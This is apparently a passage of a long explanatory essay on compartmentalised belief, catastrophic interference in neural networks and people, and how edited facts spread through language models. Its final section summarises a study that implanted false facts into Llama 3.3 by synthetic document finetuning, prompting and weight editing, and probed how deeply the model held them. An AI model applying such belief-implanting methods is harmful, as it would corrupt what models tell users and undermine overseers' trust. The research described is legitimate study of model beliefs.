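They propose rules for how the mind creates, searches and merges separate stores of beliefs. When a person enters a new place, the mind opens a new store and labels it with the person's idea of that place. For example, someone who learns the word "pusillanimous" in a café called Bar Bert will recall it faster after a reminder of the café. To find information, the mind searches the labels, not the contents. If no label fits, it tries a store labelled with something else the person has noticed, then one it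 has used recently, then the largest. If two contradictory stores become active together, they merge, and the mind deletes the weaker belief or moves it elsewhere.

If these rules are right, a correction should change the belief in the store in use but not its copies in other stores, so it may seem to work and then fail in another setting. Beliefs with the most copies should be the hardest to change. A person who brings both sides of a contradiction to mind at once should resolve it.

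The renewal of an extinguished fear fits the first prediction. Bendaña and Mandelbaum explain that the store from the place where the animal learned the fear was inactive while the fear was being extinguished somewhere else. They use the same explanation for why implicit biases, the quick associations people make with social groups, soon recover after researchers reduce them. However, latent causes and competition between memories also explain why fear returns, and researchers have tested those explanations in more detail.

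The warehouse-fire experiment fits their rules less well. In Johnson and Seifert's original version, as Bendaña and Mandelbaum report, 90% of the participants who had read the correction still referred to the flammable materials in their answers. One participant wrote that the fire spread rapidly because oil fires are hard to put out. The timing is as much a problem for this theory as for latent causes. The correction was the very next message, so it should have gone into the same store as the original claim, where the mind would have removed the contradiction. Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that mental strain or the short passage of time could have opened a second store. If so little can open a new store, it is hard to predict when a contradiction will survive.

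Bendaña and Mandelbaum also cite an experiment in which Vul and Pashler asked people to guess facts such as the percentage of the world's airports that are in the United States. Participants guessed again either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was closer to the truth than either guess alone, and the benefit was greater after the delay. Bendaña and Mandelbaum argue that if people consulted everything they knew each time, a second guess would only add error. On their account, the second guess draws on a different store and so has a different error.

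The arithmetic allows a simpler explanation. If the two guesses are equally accurate on the whole, then

average squared error of the mean = average squared error of one guess × (1 + *r*) ÷ 2

where *r* measures how closely the errors match, from 1 when they are always the same to 0 when they are unrelated. Averaging therefore helps whenever *r* is less than 1, and even with *r* at 0.8 it reduces the squared error by 10%. A person who drew on a slightly different random sample of memories from one store each time would show the same benefit.

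The claim that some beliefs resist change because the mind stores many copies of them has the least support. Bendaña and Mandelbaum think that beliefs such as "I am a good person" resist change most because nearly every store contains them. They argue that if all beliefs formed a single web, beliefs about logic and arithmetic should be the hardest to change, yet people readily accept from mathematicians that 2 + 2 need not equal 4 in some unusual algebra and would never accept from ethicists that they are bad people. This comparison is unfair, because someone can accept that such an algebra exists without giving up any belief about ordinary arithmetic. No one has found a way to count the copies of a belief either, so researchers can't yet use the number of copies to predict how strongly a person will resist a correction.

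### Whether fragments explain anything

In *Against fragmentation*, Norby argues that talk of fragments only redescribes the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Norby retells Lewis's story about a man called Magellan. A fragmentation theorist would say that Magellan acts on a belief whenever the fragment containing it is active. But in theories such as Egan's, a fragment counts as active when it guides what the person does, so the theorist has said only that Magellan acts on the belief whenever he acts on it. Psychologists could discover the conditions in which people use particular beliefs, but those discoveries would explain the behaviour without any need for fragments.

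A fragmentation theorist could make the weaker claim that people act on each of their beliefs in at least some circumstances. Norby replies that this doesn't distinguish belief from pretence. Suppose someone says that the man with the gold tooth stole their hat. A listener who knows that the tooth isn't gold may let this pass to keep the conversation going, and talk for a while as though it were gold without believing it.

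A theorist could also invent a new fragment for every action. Egan reports that Elga and Rayo recognise this danger. If the conditions in their tables were too specific, the tables would only list what a person does in each situation. Egan thinks the question of how to limit the number of fragments is urgent, but does not settle it.

Norby's objection is strongest when a theorist can posit any number of fragments. If Lewis has two maps of Princeton, we can predict much more than that he points in two directions. On Nassau Street, he should expect the sun to set along the street, and on the train he should expect it to set to one side of the tracks. If his directions and sketches also matched the maps, two fragments would explain many of his actions, and one wrong prediction would be evidence against the two-fragment account. If the prediction about the sunset failed and a theorist added a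 third fragment to explain it, Norby's objection would apply.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum avoid the charge of triviality by specifying when stores open and what happens when two are active. But another of Norby's objections applies to their theory. Memories of the same kind can have different retrieval cues. A picture of an octopus may remind someone of facts about octopuses but not facts about spiders, even though one memory system handles both. That person could believe that octopuses have eight legs, that every eight-legged creature is an arachnid and that octopuses are not arachnids, and never consider the three together. Contradictory beliefs therefore don't have to be in separate stores.

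Researchers could test for separate stores by teaching people several unrelated facts in each of two rooms. If each room had its own store, a reminder of one fact should make the others from the same room easier to recall. Correcting a fact from one room should also leave people's beliefs about closely related facts from the other room unchanged. The existing evidence only partly supports separate stores. People remember things better in the place where they learned them, and they forget what they are carrying more often after walking through a doorway. But this could also happen if there were a single store and rooms were good cues for the memories in it.

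Bendaña and Mandelbaum see no important difference between two stores that the mind opens one at a time and one store that is only half accessible. They say they have no idea how to tell a poor search from poor organisation. If they are right, claiming that the stores are separate adds little to the claim that people retrieve only some of what they know. Murez writes in *Belief Fragments and Mental Files* that positing fragments risks either explaining very little or conflicting with the evidence. Bendaña and Mandelbaum don't claim to have proved their theory, and they suspect that the truth lies somewhere between separate fragments and a single web.

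Some apparent compartments may have nothing to do with storage or retrieval. Levy, in *Belief and the failure to act or infer*, argues against theories that divide belief into several psychological kinds, but his explanations also apply here. Students who accept evolution often reason in ways that contradict it. Levy thinks many of them have learned little more than that all life has a common ancestor, so they don't know what else follows. In other cases, people don't believe what they say. When researchers followed up a finding that 4% of Americans were swallowing bleach to prevent or treat COVID-19, they removed people who gave absurd answers to other questions, such as that they had died of a heart attack. No cases remained after they also removed accidents and mistaken clicks.

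Levy's explanations don't fit Lewis, who was sincere and knew what followed from a street's direction. They don't fit the bushfire experts either, whose predictions changed with a fire's label. So some people use contradictory knowledge in different situations, but the evidence doesn't show that they store it separately.

### Whether compartments are rational

Nobody could do without compartments entirely, even though they look like a defect. Sotala (2010), in *Compartmentalization as a passive phenomenon*, argues that people mostly fail to connect their beliefs and rarely put up barriers between them. For example, Sotala nearly answered that a pen dropped on the Moon would float in place, then remembered that astronauts had walked there and worked out that it would fall.

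A reader of Sotala's essay pointed out that checking a large set of beliefs for contradictions is a notoriously hard problem in computer science. The simplest method is to try every combination of true and false for the claims involved. With 300 claims there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Other methods are often much faster, but no known method is fast in every case.

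These limits make it reasonable to consult only some beliefs at a time, as long as they are the relevant ones. Egan gives the example of a driver in Baltimore, who needs to remember that city's streets but not New Brunswick's. The friend in the power cut also consulted only some beliefs, but left out relevant ones.

Storing beliefs in separate fragments can also limit the harm that errors do. Egan argues that someone who can't help forming beliefs in an unreliable way is better off if those beliefs guide only a little of what they do. When the evidence strongly supports a claim, a person who denies it in every situation is worse off than one who accepts it in some situations and has no opinion in others, even though only the first person's beliefs are unified. Egan also imagines a philosophy student who becomes convinced that nothing causes anything else, and who might do well to argue for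 this in the seminar but forget it when playing billiards.

Members of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, debated the same question around 2010. LessWrong's *Compartmentalization* gives the standard example of a religious scientist who doesn't think scientifically outside the laboratory. Anna Salamon argued that many techniques for reasoning well work by breaking down such divisions. Others thought the divisions protect people, like the watertight compartments of a warship, because most people hold at least one mistaken idea that would do harm if they acted on all its consequences. Salamon agreed there was a danger, but thought it came from letting one new claim override everything else a person knows. People could avoid this by weighing the claim against their experience and common sense, whereas a compartment keeps a bad idea away from the evidence that might correct it.

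Contradictory fragments can also cost a person money. Suppose Lewis is 95% sure of his directions wherever he is. On Nassau Street, someone sells him a ticket for 90 cents that pays a dollar if the street runs roughly east–west. Later, on the train, the same person sells him another for 90 cents that pays a dollar if the street runs roughly north–south. Each ticket seems worth 95 cents to him when he buys it. But at most one can pay out, and he has spent $1.80, so he is certain to lose at least 80 cents. Few people meet someone who knows their fragments well enough to exploit them like this, and the threat of such a loss might not justify the effort of checking every belief. But the example does show that a set of beliefs can be flawed as a whole even when each fragment is consistent.

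Whether that makes Lewis irrational depends on whether any rule of rationality applies across fragments. Bendaña (2024), in *Fragmentation and Some Applications*, argues that rules of rationality cannot both be impersonal and apply across fragments. If none applies across them, then having fragmented beliefs is never irrational, however badly the fragments contradict each other. But Bendaña finds compelling examples of rules that do apply across them, so both answers have drawbacks.

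Lewis later applied a standard only within compartments. He proposed that a person who knows two things in different compartments may not know them both together. Spectre's *Compartmentalized Knowledge* (2018) shows that this undermines another part of Lewis's theory. Lewis held that people lose their everyday knowledge while they are thinking about possibilities they can't rule out, such as being a brain in a vat. But if knowledge comes in compartments, someone could think about the vat and still keep their everyday knowledge.

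A more modest rule would apply once a person notices the contradiction. Egan suggests that a sensible response is to compare the evidence for the conflicting beliefs and give up the one with less support. Lewis could not have been expected to compare every pair of his beliefs about Princeton. But if he had noticed that the street and the railway could not both run as he thought, and had kept both beliefs anyway, his limited memory would no longer have excused him.

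## How new learning overwrites old knowledge in networks and in people

Lewis's contradictory beliefs about Princeton lasted because he rarely used them together. Knowledge in a neural network is less protected in this way because most of the network's answers depend on the same weights. Experiments that gave people and networks the same tasks only partly support the common view that networks forget and people don't.

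### How much one answer moves another

For a network with a single layer, like the two-weight example with questions A and B, simple arithmetic gives the damage exactly. One training step on B changes each weight by

learning rate × error on B × B's input to that weight

The error is the right answer minus the network's answer, and the learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step. Multiplying these changes by A's inputs and adding them up gives the effect on A:

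change in the answer to A = learning rate × error on B × overlap of A and B

Mathematicians call this overlap the dot product.

Suppose A has the inputs (1, 0) and B has the inputs (0.8, 0.6), so their overlap is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. With weights of 4 and 3, the network answers 4 to A and 5 to B. The right answer to B then changes to 10, so the network's answer is too low by 5. At a learning rate of 0.1, one training step on B raises the answer to B by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and the answer to A by 0.1 × 5 × 0.8 = 0.4. By the time the network answers 10 to B, its answer to A has risen from 4 to 8. If B had the inputs (0, 1) instead, the overlap would be 0, and training on B would not change the answer to A.

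Overlap causes interference when two answers should not change together, but it produces transfer when they should. If the right answer to A had risen to 8 at the same time, training on B would have taught the network both new answers.

The network in this example can also store both answers, since weights of 4 and about 11.3 give 4 for A and 10 for B. Training on B alone doesn't reach these weights, but alternating between A and B does. Retraining A until it is right again leaves B wrong by 3.2, retraining B then leaves A wrong by 2.56, and each further switch shrinks the remaining error by a fifth. By the tenth round, relearning B changes the answer for A by less than 0.1. Researchers call this mixing of old and new examples interleaved training, and training on one thing at a time blocked training. The network loses A under blocked training because of the order of the examples, not a lack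 of capacity.

In a network with several layers, two inputs that have nothing in common can produce similar patterns of activity in the middle layers. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, attributed most severe forgetting to overlap between these patterns.

### Networks that forgot how to add one

In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen showed that new learning can severely disrupt old knowledge in networks, an effect researchers had long known about but often described as mild. They trained an ordinary network on the 17 sums that add 1 to a number from 1 to 9, in either order, until it got all of them right. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that add 2. French recounts that within five rounds of the new sums, the share of old sums the network got right fell from 100% to 20%. It was 1% after ten rounds and zero by the fifteenth. McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic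 interference, and Ratcliff independently found it in networks of other types and sizes.

People also forget when they learn new answers to old questions, but more slowly than networks do. In a 1959 experiment, Barnes and Underwood had people learn pairs such as the nonsense syllable "dax" with the word "regal", then learn a new word for each syllable. McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) compared the two results in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*. People could still recall more than half of the first list after their performance on the second had stopped improving. The network lost virtually all of the first list before it got any answers right on the second. Its inputs included a signal showing which list was in use, but training on one list at a time did not teach it to use that signal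 to keep the lists apart.

Some of this forgetting is only partial. Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how long a network took to relearn what it had apparently lost. It often relearned very quickly, so its weights must have kept some trace. Later researchers found other cases in which the network had lost more.

French thought that some animals might forget catastrophically too. Rats learned to expect food 40 seconds after a trial began, then 8 seconds, then 40 again. They returned to 40 seconds no faster than they had switched to 8, as if they had kept nothing from the first training. Other rats learned both delays together and could later switch quickly between them, even after a long period with only one. We would expect both results from a simple network. The first result differs from the extinction experiments, in which a fear that rats seemed to have lost came back.

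### A fast store and a slow one

The brain also learns by changing the connections between its cells, so it should have the same difficulty. McClelland and colleagues proposed that it copes by having two learning systems, a theory known as complementary learning systems. The hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, and the areas around it store particular episodes quickly. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, slowly learns what many episodes have in common.

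The theory grew out of observations of an unusual form of amnesia. Surgeons removed much of the hippocampus and nearby tissue from both sides of the brain of a patient known as HM, who could then no longer form lasting memories of new events. HM also lost memories from the weeks and months before the operation, but kept older ones, along with normal intelligence. In other patients the lost period stretched back 15 years or more. In rats it was shorter. When researchers damaged the hippocampus within a day of an experience, the rats behaved as though the experience had never happened, but when they waited longer, much of the memory survived. Memories therefore seem to depend on the hippocampus at first and gradually stop depending on it.

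According to the theory, the hippocampus represents each episode with a small number of active cells that respond to its particular combination of features. Two similar episodes therefore share few cells, and storing one does little damage to the memory of the other. The neocortex uses overlapping patterns, which allow knowledge about one thing to be applied to similar things, but it changes only a little each time. The two are linked by replay, in which the hippocampus reactivates recent episodes while the animal rests or sleeps. Each reactivation adjusts the neocortex slightly, interleaved with the animal's other experiences and memories. In terms of the arithmetic above, the hippocampus keeps the overlap near zero, while the neocortex has a large overlap and limits the resulting interference through a low learning rate and interleaved training.

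Replay can also change what a memory contains. McClelland and colleagues imagine someone at a grandfather's 70th birthday party watching Neil Armstrong step onto the moon. If the person later recalls Armstrong's words in many settings and seldom thinks of the party, the neocortex will retain the words but not the party.

To show why the brain would need both systems, McClelland and colleagues used a small network designed by David Rumelhart. It had learned facts about plants and animals, such as that a robin is a bird and can fly, and had come to represent similar things by similar internal patterns. When a network of this kind learned that a sparrow is a bird, it gave the sparrow a pattern like those of the robin and the canary, so it could correctly answer questions about what sparrows do without being trained on them. McClelland and colleagues then taught the network about penguins, which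 are birds that swim and can't fly. When they trained it on penguins alone, it learned the new facts quickly but began to treat all animals, and to some extent even plants, as things that swim and don't fly. Its answers about fish improved slightly, but its answers about other birds became much worse. When they mixed the penguin in with all the old facts, the network learned more slowly but kept almost all of what it had already learned.

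Learning about the penguin damaged the network's knowledge of the robin because their representations overlapped. The same kind of overlap had helped the network apply what it knew about the robin to the sparrow. Several engineers reduced the overlap in the early 1990s, but doing so makes a network much worse at using what related things have in common. McClelland and colleagues concluded that a single store can't learn an exception immediately and also keep its general knowledge intact, and that a brain therefore needs a separate store to hold the exception while the general store gradually learns it.

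The theory explains the amnesia and the behaviour of networks with one idea, but in 1995 its central step had only partial support. Recordings from 50 to 100 cells at a time in the rat hippocampus showed that cells active together while a rat explored were active together again when it slept afterwards, but not when it slept beforehand. There was little direct evidence that these reactivations restored patterns in the neocortex, and McClelland and colleagues called their account provisional.

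People are not immune to interference, even with two systems. *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning* (Brashers-Krug et al., 1995) reported that later learning catastrophically interfered with a learned movement task under some conditions but seemed to leave it untouched under others, which suggested that motor skills need time to become stable. The neuroscientist Michael Merzenich told McClelland and colleagues about monkeys and people who had repeated the same movement so often that their brains no longer clearly distinguished the parts of the limb. They lost control of the limb and recovered by practising varied exercises, much as interleaving protected the network.

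### One garden at a time

Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*, found that people remembered two tasks better after practising them one at a time than in a mixed order, the reverse of what we would expect if people learned as simple networks do. About 200 people decided which trees to plant in two gardens. For example, leafy trees might grow best in one garden and trees with many branches in the other. Participants had to learn this from seeing how each tree grew. Everyone had 200 attempts in each garden. One group did all 200 in one garden and then all 200 in the other, a second switched gardens every 20 trees, a third switched every 2 trees, and a fourth had the gardens in random order. All four groups then took a test with new trees, no feedback and the gardens in random order.

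The group that had switched gardens only once did best, beating the random-order group by 0.47 standard deviations and the group that had switched every two trees by 0.80. It did better even on the test trees that came just after a change of garden, although it had practised such a change only once and the others many times. The participants' choices suggest that blocked training helped because people then tended to judge the trees in each garden by the one feature that mattered there, whereas after random training they were more likely to mix the two features into a single compromise rule and use it in both gardens.

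An image-recognition network trained on pictures of the same trees and gardens did the opposite. When the gardens came in random order, it soon scored almost perfectly on both. With blocked training, it mastered the first garden and then the second, but by then its answers about the first were no better than guesses. This network, too, failed to use an available cue, since its input included the picture of the garden. That makes sense because a cue that never changes during a block can't help reduce errors within that block.

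Flesch and colleagues excluded participants who scored 55% or less on the test, but this would not have removed someone who had mastered one garden and completely forgotten the other, since that person would have scored about 75%. However, the networks began with random weights and saw 10,000 trees per garden, while the adults had been looking at trees all their lives. To narrow this gap, the researchers first trained a network to compress and reconstruct pictures of trees, without any information about the gardens. It learned to represent leafiness and branchiness. A network that started from these features forgot less of the first garden, though it still forgot a good deal. Similarly, in another experiment, people who already sorted the trees by leafiness and branchiness before training gained the most from blocked practice.

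The benefit of blocked training for people also depends on the task. When Flesch and colleagues changed the rules so that each garden required a combination of leafiness and branchiness, which is hard to put into words, blocked training no longer improved people's scores. It still made their two rules more distinct, but they also made more careless errors. Other researchers have found that mixed practice works better for some sports skills and for mathematics. Blocked training has also helped people learn from stories. In *Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas*, people read 200 short stories, each set in one of two cafés, and guessed at each step what would happen next. Nobody told them that the café determined how events tended to unfold. They learned better when the stories from each café came in blocks, whereas standard networks should do almost perfectly with mixed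 stories and suffer interference from blocked ones.

Networks of other designs do show the human pattern of learning better from blocked examples. *Reconciling Shared versus Context-Specific Information in a Neural Network Model* (2023) reproduced the result with the café stories by adding a component that infers latent causes, and *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* used a gate that responds to context to explain the benefit of blocks. Even ordinary language models can show the pattern without these additions. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (2024) found that they did better with blocked examples when the examples were in the prompt. Learning from a prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so later examples can't overwrite earlier ones there. The contrast that Flesch and colleagues found may therefore be between learning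 by changing connections and learning by keeping recent examples in view, both of which the brain probably uses, rather than between people and machines.

### Six plants on a ring

The two gardens had unrelated rules and a visible label, but everyday tasks are often similar, and nobody announces when one ends and the next begins. Someone who speaks French will learn Italian faster than someone who speaks Korean, but may then start putting Italian words into French sentences. Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, giving people and networks the same lessons.

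The participants learned where six imaginary plants grew on a planet, shown as a ring. For each plant they turned a dial to its summer location, saw the right answer, then did the same for its winter location. The angle between the two locations was the same for all six plants, for example 120 degrees clockwise, so anyone who noticed the rule could work out winter from summer. After ten rounds, six new plants appeared without announcement. For 103 people the rule stayed the same, for 101 it shifted by 30 degrees, and for another 101 it shifted by 180 degrees. After ten rounds with the new plants, the original six returned for ten more. This time the participants saw the right answers for summer but not for winter, so they had to rely on whatever rule they now had. Each of the 305 people had a matching network that received the same plants in the same order, 100 times over.

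Holton and colleagues scored each answer from 1 for the exact location to 0 for the opposite side of the ring, so guessing would average 0.5. They measured transfer as the change in the winter score from the last round of old plants to the first round of new ones. People transferred more when the rules were more alike. Compared with a 180-degree shift, their transfer was about 0.24 higher (1.33 standard deviations) when the rule was unchanged and about 0.18 higher (0.93 standard deviations) when it shifted by 30 degrees. In the networks, the corresponding gaps were 0.94 and 0.80. These gaps were so large because, after a 180-degree shift, the networks kept applying the old rule in full and gave answers almost directly opposite the right location. People's answers after the same shift were scattered all around the ring.

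When the original plants came back, people whose rule had shifted by only 30 degrees were more likely to mistakenly use the new rule on them than people whose rule had shifted by 180 degrees. The difference was about 20 percentage points, or 0.53 standard deviations, and was similar in the initial sample (0.55) and a replication (0.50). This comparison leaves out the 28 people, 14% of the two groups, who had never learned the second rule and so could not confuse it with the first. The networks showed the same pattern in an extreme form. After a 30-degree shift they used the new rule for every old plant, and after a 180-degree shift they went back to the old rule without any loss.

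### Shared and separate patterns

Each network had 12 inputs (one for each plant), a middle layer of 50 units and four outputs, which gave the summer and winter locations as coordinates. The first set of weights turned a plant into a pattern across the middle layer, and the second turned that pattern into locations. Each plant had its own weights in the first set, so training on new plants could not change the weights for old ones. The rule could transfer from one group of plants to the other only through the second set, which all the plants shared. A network with only one layer would have shown neither transfer nor interference in this task, because the inputs for different plants do not overlap.

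Holton and colleagues found that after training on the first six plants, the middle layer's patterns lay on a two-dimensional plane within the 50 dimensions available. When the rule stayed the same or shifted by 30 degrees, the patterns for the new plants lay on the same plane, with an angle of 0 degrees between the two groups. The network learned the second task quickly by adjusting its existing patterns, and so lost the first rule. When the rule shifted by 180 degrees, the network formed a second plane at right angles to the first. Its errors stopped falling for a while as it did this, but it retained the first rule.

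The coding of the locations shows why 180 degrees was enough to separate them. A location is a pair of coordinates, its cosine and sine. Take two plants that share a summer location of 0 degrees. With a rule of 120 degrees, the four outputs should be (1, 0, −0.5, 0.87), and with a rule of 300 degrees they should be (1, 0, 0.5, −0.87). Multiplying these term by term and adding gives zero. In general, when two rules differ by an angle *d*, the overlap is

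(1 + cos *d*) ÷ 2

on a scale where 1 means the same pattern. That gives 0.93 for a shift of 30 degrees and 0 for a shift of 180. A shift of 90 degrees, which most people would call a large change, would still leave an overlap of 0.5. So the networks that kept both rules had met the one shift that made them fully independent in this coding. The people, of course, may have coded the ring in some other way, and Holton and colleagues tested them only on shifts of 30 and 180 degrees.

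Interference requires both overlap and disagreement, so tasks that are similar but not identical should interfere most. Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, found that networks forgot most when two tasks depended on features of intermediate similarity. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* reports a comparable pattern in people's brains and in a network, where tasks with similar but not identical dimensions interfered with each other.

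### Lumpers and splitters

The average for the people with a 30-degree shift combines two kinds of learner. Of the 80 who had learned the second rule, 38 mostly used it on the old plants and 42 mostly went back to the first rule. Holton and colleagues called the first group lumpers and the second group splitters, Charles Darwin's names for naturalists who prefer to merge species and those who prefer to divide them.

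Lumpers did better wherever the shared rule helped. They lost less accuracy when the new plants were introduced (by 0.89 standard deviations) and were better at locating plants from the first group whose winter locations they had never been shown (0.62). Splitters did better at remembering individual plants, so lumpers weren't simply trying harder. Splitters were more accurate on summer locations, which no rule could supply (0.76), and better at recalling whether a plant had first appeared early or halfway through (0.81).

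Networks also divided in this way, depending on the size of their initial weights. A network with tiny initial weights has to build its internal patterns as it learns, and they come to reflect the rule that all the plants share. Researchers call this rich learning. A network with large random initial weights starts with a distinctive pattern for each plant and mainly learns to read answers off these patterns, which researchers call lazy learning. Rich networks always used the new rule on the old plants, while lazy networks gave it a weight of only 0.20.

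| | Lumpers | Splitters | Rich networks | Lazy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost when the new plants arrived | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Accuracy on the plant with no winter feedback | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Accuracy on summer locations | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The angle between the planes for old and new plants was about half a degree in the rich networks and 75 degrees in the lazy ones. Nobody recorded the participants' brain activity, so it is unknown whether splitters also kept the plants apart internally. The starting size of a network's weights has no obvious counterpart in a person. Still, the match shows that a single difference in how a network represents the plants can produce the whole set of strengths and weaknesses.

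The splitters' results fit poorly with the idea that they kept the two rules in separate compartments. Someone who had learned both rules and kept them apart should have had no trouble with the plant that lacked winter feedback, but splitters were worse at it. Holton and colleagues think splitters may have relied more on memorising locations. The researchers also tried networks that used replay, protected important weights or divided the work between modules, but none matched the splitters as well as the lazy networks did.

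It is less clear that the lumpers had forgotten anything. Nobody told them that there were two tasks, and nobody showed them a correct winter location during the final rounds. A person who had learned a rule of 120 degrees and then met plants that followed 150 might reasonably decide that the planet's rule had changed, or that their first estimate had been off, and apply the new estimate to every plant. That would be belief revision, and the person would consider it successful. The lumpers' answers fit a single shifted rule better than a mixture of two rules, which is what one would expect whether they had forgotten the first rule or revised it. Testing how fast they relearned the first rule, as Hetherington and Seidenberg did with networks, or asking them what it had been, would help distinguish forgetting from revision.

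### How far people escape interference

The results rule out the strong claim that people add new knowledge without disturbing the old. People and networks both suffered more interference in the same condition, and the people who transferred most also kept least of the first rule. The results still support a weaker claim, that people sometimes forget less than networks do, or forget more gradually. About half the people with a 30-degree shift returned to the old rule, whereas every standard network abandoned it. People who learned word lists lost them gradually, while a network lost them all at once. Flesch's participants, who could see which garden they were in and had unrelated rules to learn, benefited from the same schedule that made a network forget.

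The two comparisons also used different kinds of network task. The rules were independent in both the 180-degree condition and the tree experiment, but the network kept its old knowledge in the first and lost it in the second. In the 180-degree condition, the planet's new plants had their own new inputs and weights. In the tree experiment, the same trees required different answers in different gardens through the same outputs, so the network had to resolve the conflict with weights it already used. Independent rules therefore do not guarantee that a network will keep its old knowledge.

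Transfer can sometimes occur without interference. Shan and colleagues trained a network on six tasks in sequence, with a separate system that inferred the current part of a task and activated the matching component. Later tasks reused components from earlier ones, and learning them sometimes improved performance on the earlier tasks. However, the system needed information about which task it was doing, which the people and networks in the planet experiment did not have.

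The networks in the plant experiment had about 800 weights, against billions in a large language model, and they were linear, meaning their outputs were only weighted sums of their inputs. Holton and colleagues found the main effects again in slightly more complex networks, but left larger ones to future work. Scale may matter less than what the network has already learned. French describes simulations in which catastrophic interference disappeared after a network had trained on random examples from a well-structured subject, because new examples then resembled the old ones and required similar outputs. A language model has had far more of this preparation than any of the networks in these experiments. But Rumelhart's network had also learned its subject well before it was trained on the penguin, and training on that one exception alone still damaged its earlier learning. Prior knowledge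 seems to protect a network much less when new facts break the pattern it has learned than when they fit it.

The human side of the experiment is just as limited, because it took about 35 minutes and participants could not sleep between learning one rule and the next. If McClelland and colleagues are right, that left hardly any time for replay to build the first rule into the slower system, so the experiment may have tested people when their knowledge was easiest to overwrite. A French speaker who takes up Italian has used French for years and continues to hear both languages, which is interleaved training of a sort. A half-hour task can't show how much French they would lose without that practice.

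## How far a changed fact spreads through a language model

A network can also fail in the opposite way to interference, by learning a new fact but keeping old answers that the fact should have changed. For example, a model that learns that a woman has become a citizen of Japan should change its answer about who her head of state is, but not its answers about other people. If sharing one set of weights were enough to make a model's beliefs consistent, the model would do this automatically.

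### One edit in an artificial world

To measure how well an edit spreads, researchers need to know which other answers should change and by how much. This is often unclear for real facts. Hase and colleagues give the example of learning that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, which could mean that both are American, both Canadian or both something else. So in 2024 they built an artificial world in which they could calculate the right answers. They took names and properties from Wikidata, an online database, and generated simple sentences in which some properties made others more likely. For instance, where a person had studied affected their probable occupation.

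They trained a small transformer, with 83 million weights, until it had memorised more than 90% of the 100,000 facts in these sentences. They also built a Bayesian model that counted the same sentences and calculated the probability of each occupation as

P(occupation) = sum over all schools of P(school) × P(occupation, given school)

Suppose that 60% of one school's graduates become film producers and 10% become politicians, while another school's figures are 5% and 70%. Someone who is 95% likely to have attended the first school and 5% likely to have attended the second has a 57% chance of being a producer and a 13% chance of being a politician. If new evidence makes the second school 95% likely instead, the chances become 8% and 67%.

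Hase and colleagues then finetuned the language model on one new fact at a time and compared its answers with the Bayesian ones. One edit changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied. Her most likely occupation should then have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the language model did not give the new answer. Across all the edits that should have changed a second answer, the model got the edited fact right 100% of the time and the dependent fact 1% of the time. Its answers about other people hardly changed.

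The result may be partly due to the model itself. It could have memorised each person's occupation separately, without learning that occupations depend on schools. It also seems never to have learned what words such as "not" and "true" mean, and it was very small even by 2024 standards.

Hase and colleagues also offer a more general explanation. Revising a belief requires working out what else depends on it. A model's earlier training doesn't teach it to do this when its weights change, because the text it learned from and the human ratings developers used to make it more truthful were both fixed. An edit also lacks context. Someone who heard that Seattle's Space Needle was in London would want to know who said so and whether anyone had moved it, but the training example contains only the claim. Models may still have some relevant ability, since Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that they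 sometimes learn more during finetuning from sources that have proved informative.

### How deeply a model believes something

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether a much larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, could come to treat a false fact like one it had learned in its original training. They measured what they call belief depth in three ways. First, they tested whether the model used the fact in tasks that involved it only indirectly. For example, a model that believes cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should write that temperature into the code for a smart oven, and allow for it when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Second, they tested whether the belief survived scrutiny. Third, they tested whether the model's internal activity for the false statement resembled its activity for true ones.

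The researchers tried three methods of implanting 24 false facts. The simplest was a persuasive prompt, the best of 20 that another AI model had written. Direct editing changed selected weights to replace one answer with another, such as 350 with 450. In synthetic document finetuning, the most elaborate method, an AI model wrote news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other documents set in a world where the false fact was true. The researchers then finetuned Llama on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

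Direct editing often implanted one aspect of a fact but failed to produce a coherent belief. Prompting worked well in related tasks, but the model often abandoned the fact when told to scrutinise it. Training on synthetic documents worked best overall. The beliefs it implanted usually affected related tasks and survived scrutiny, and giving a reasoning model more time to think made little difference. The variety of the documents seems to matter, because training on paraphrases of a single description produced less general beliefs.

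Slocum and colleagues used four classes of false fact, and the method worked less well when a fact contradicted more of what the model had already learned. In one test, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell false statements from true ones using a smaller model's internal activity.

| Class of false fact | Example | Could the probe tell it from true facts after document training? |
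|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | No |
| Event before the data ended | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | In two of five cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly yes |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Mostly yes |

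A positive result from the probe does not prove disbelief. The documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up traces of those words.

The clearest sign of inconsistency came from the false law of gravity, under which doubling the distance between two objects cuts the force between them to an eighth instead of a quarter. The finetuned model used this law to solve physics problems. But when Slocum and colleagues showed it a text that stated the same law and asked what was wrong with the text, it could identify the law as false. Like Lewis with his two maps of Princeton, the model relied on contradictory information in different situations, even though all of it came from one set of weights.

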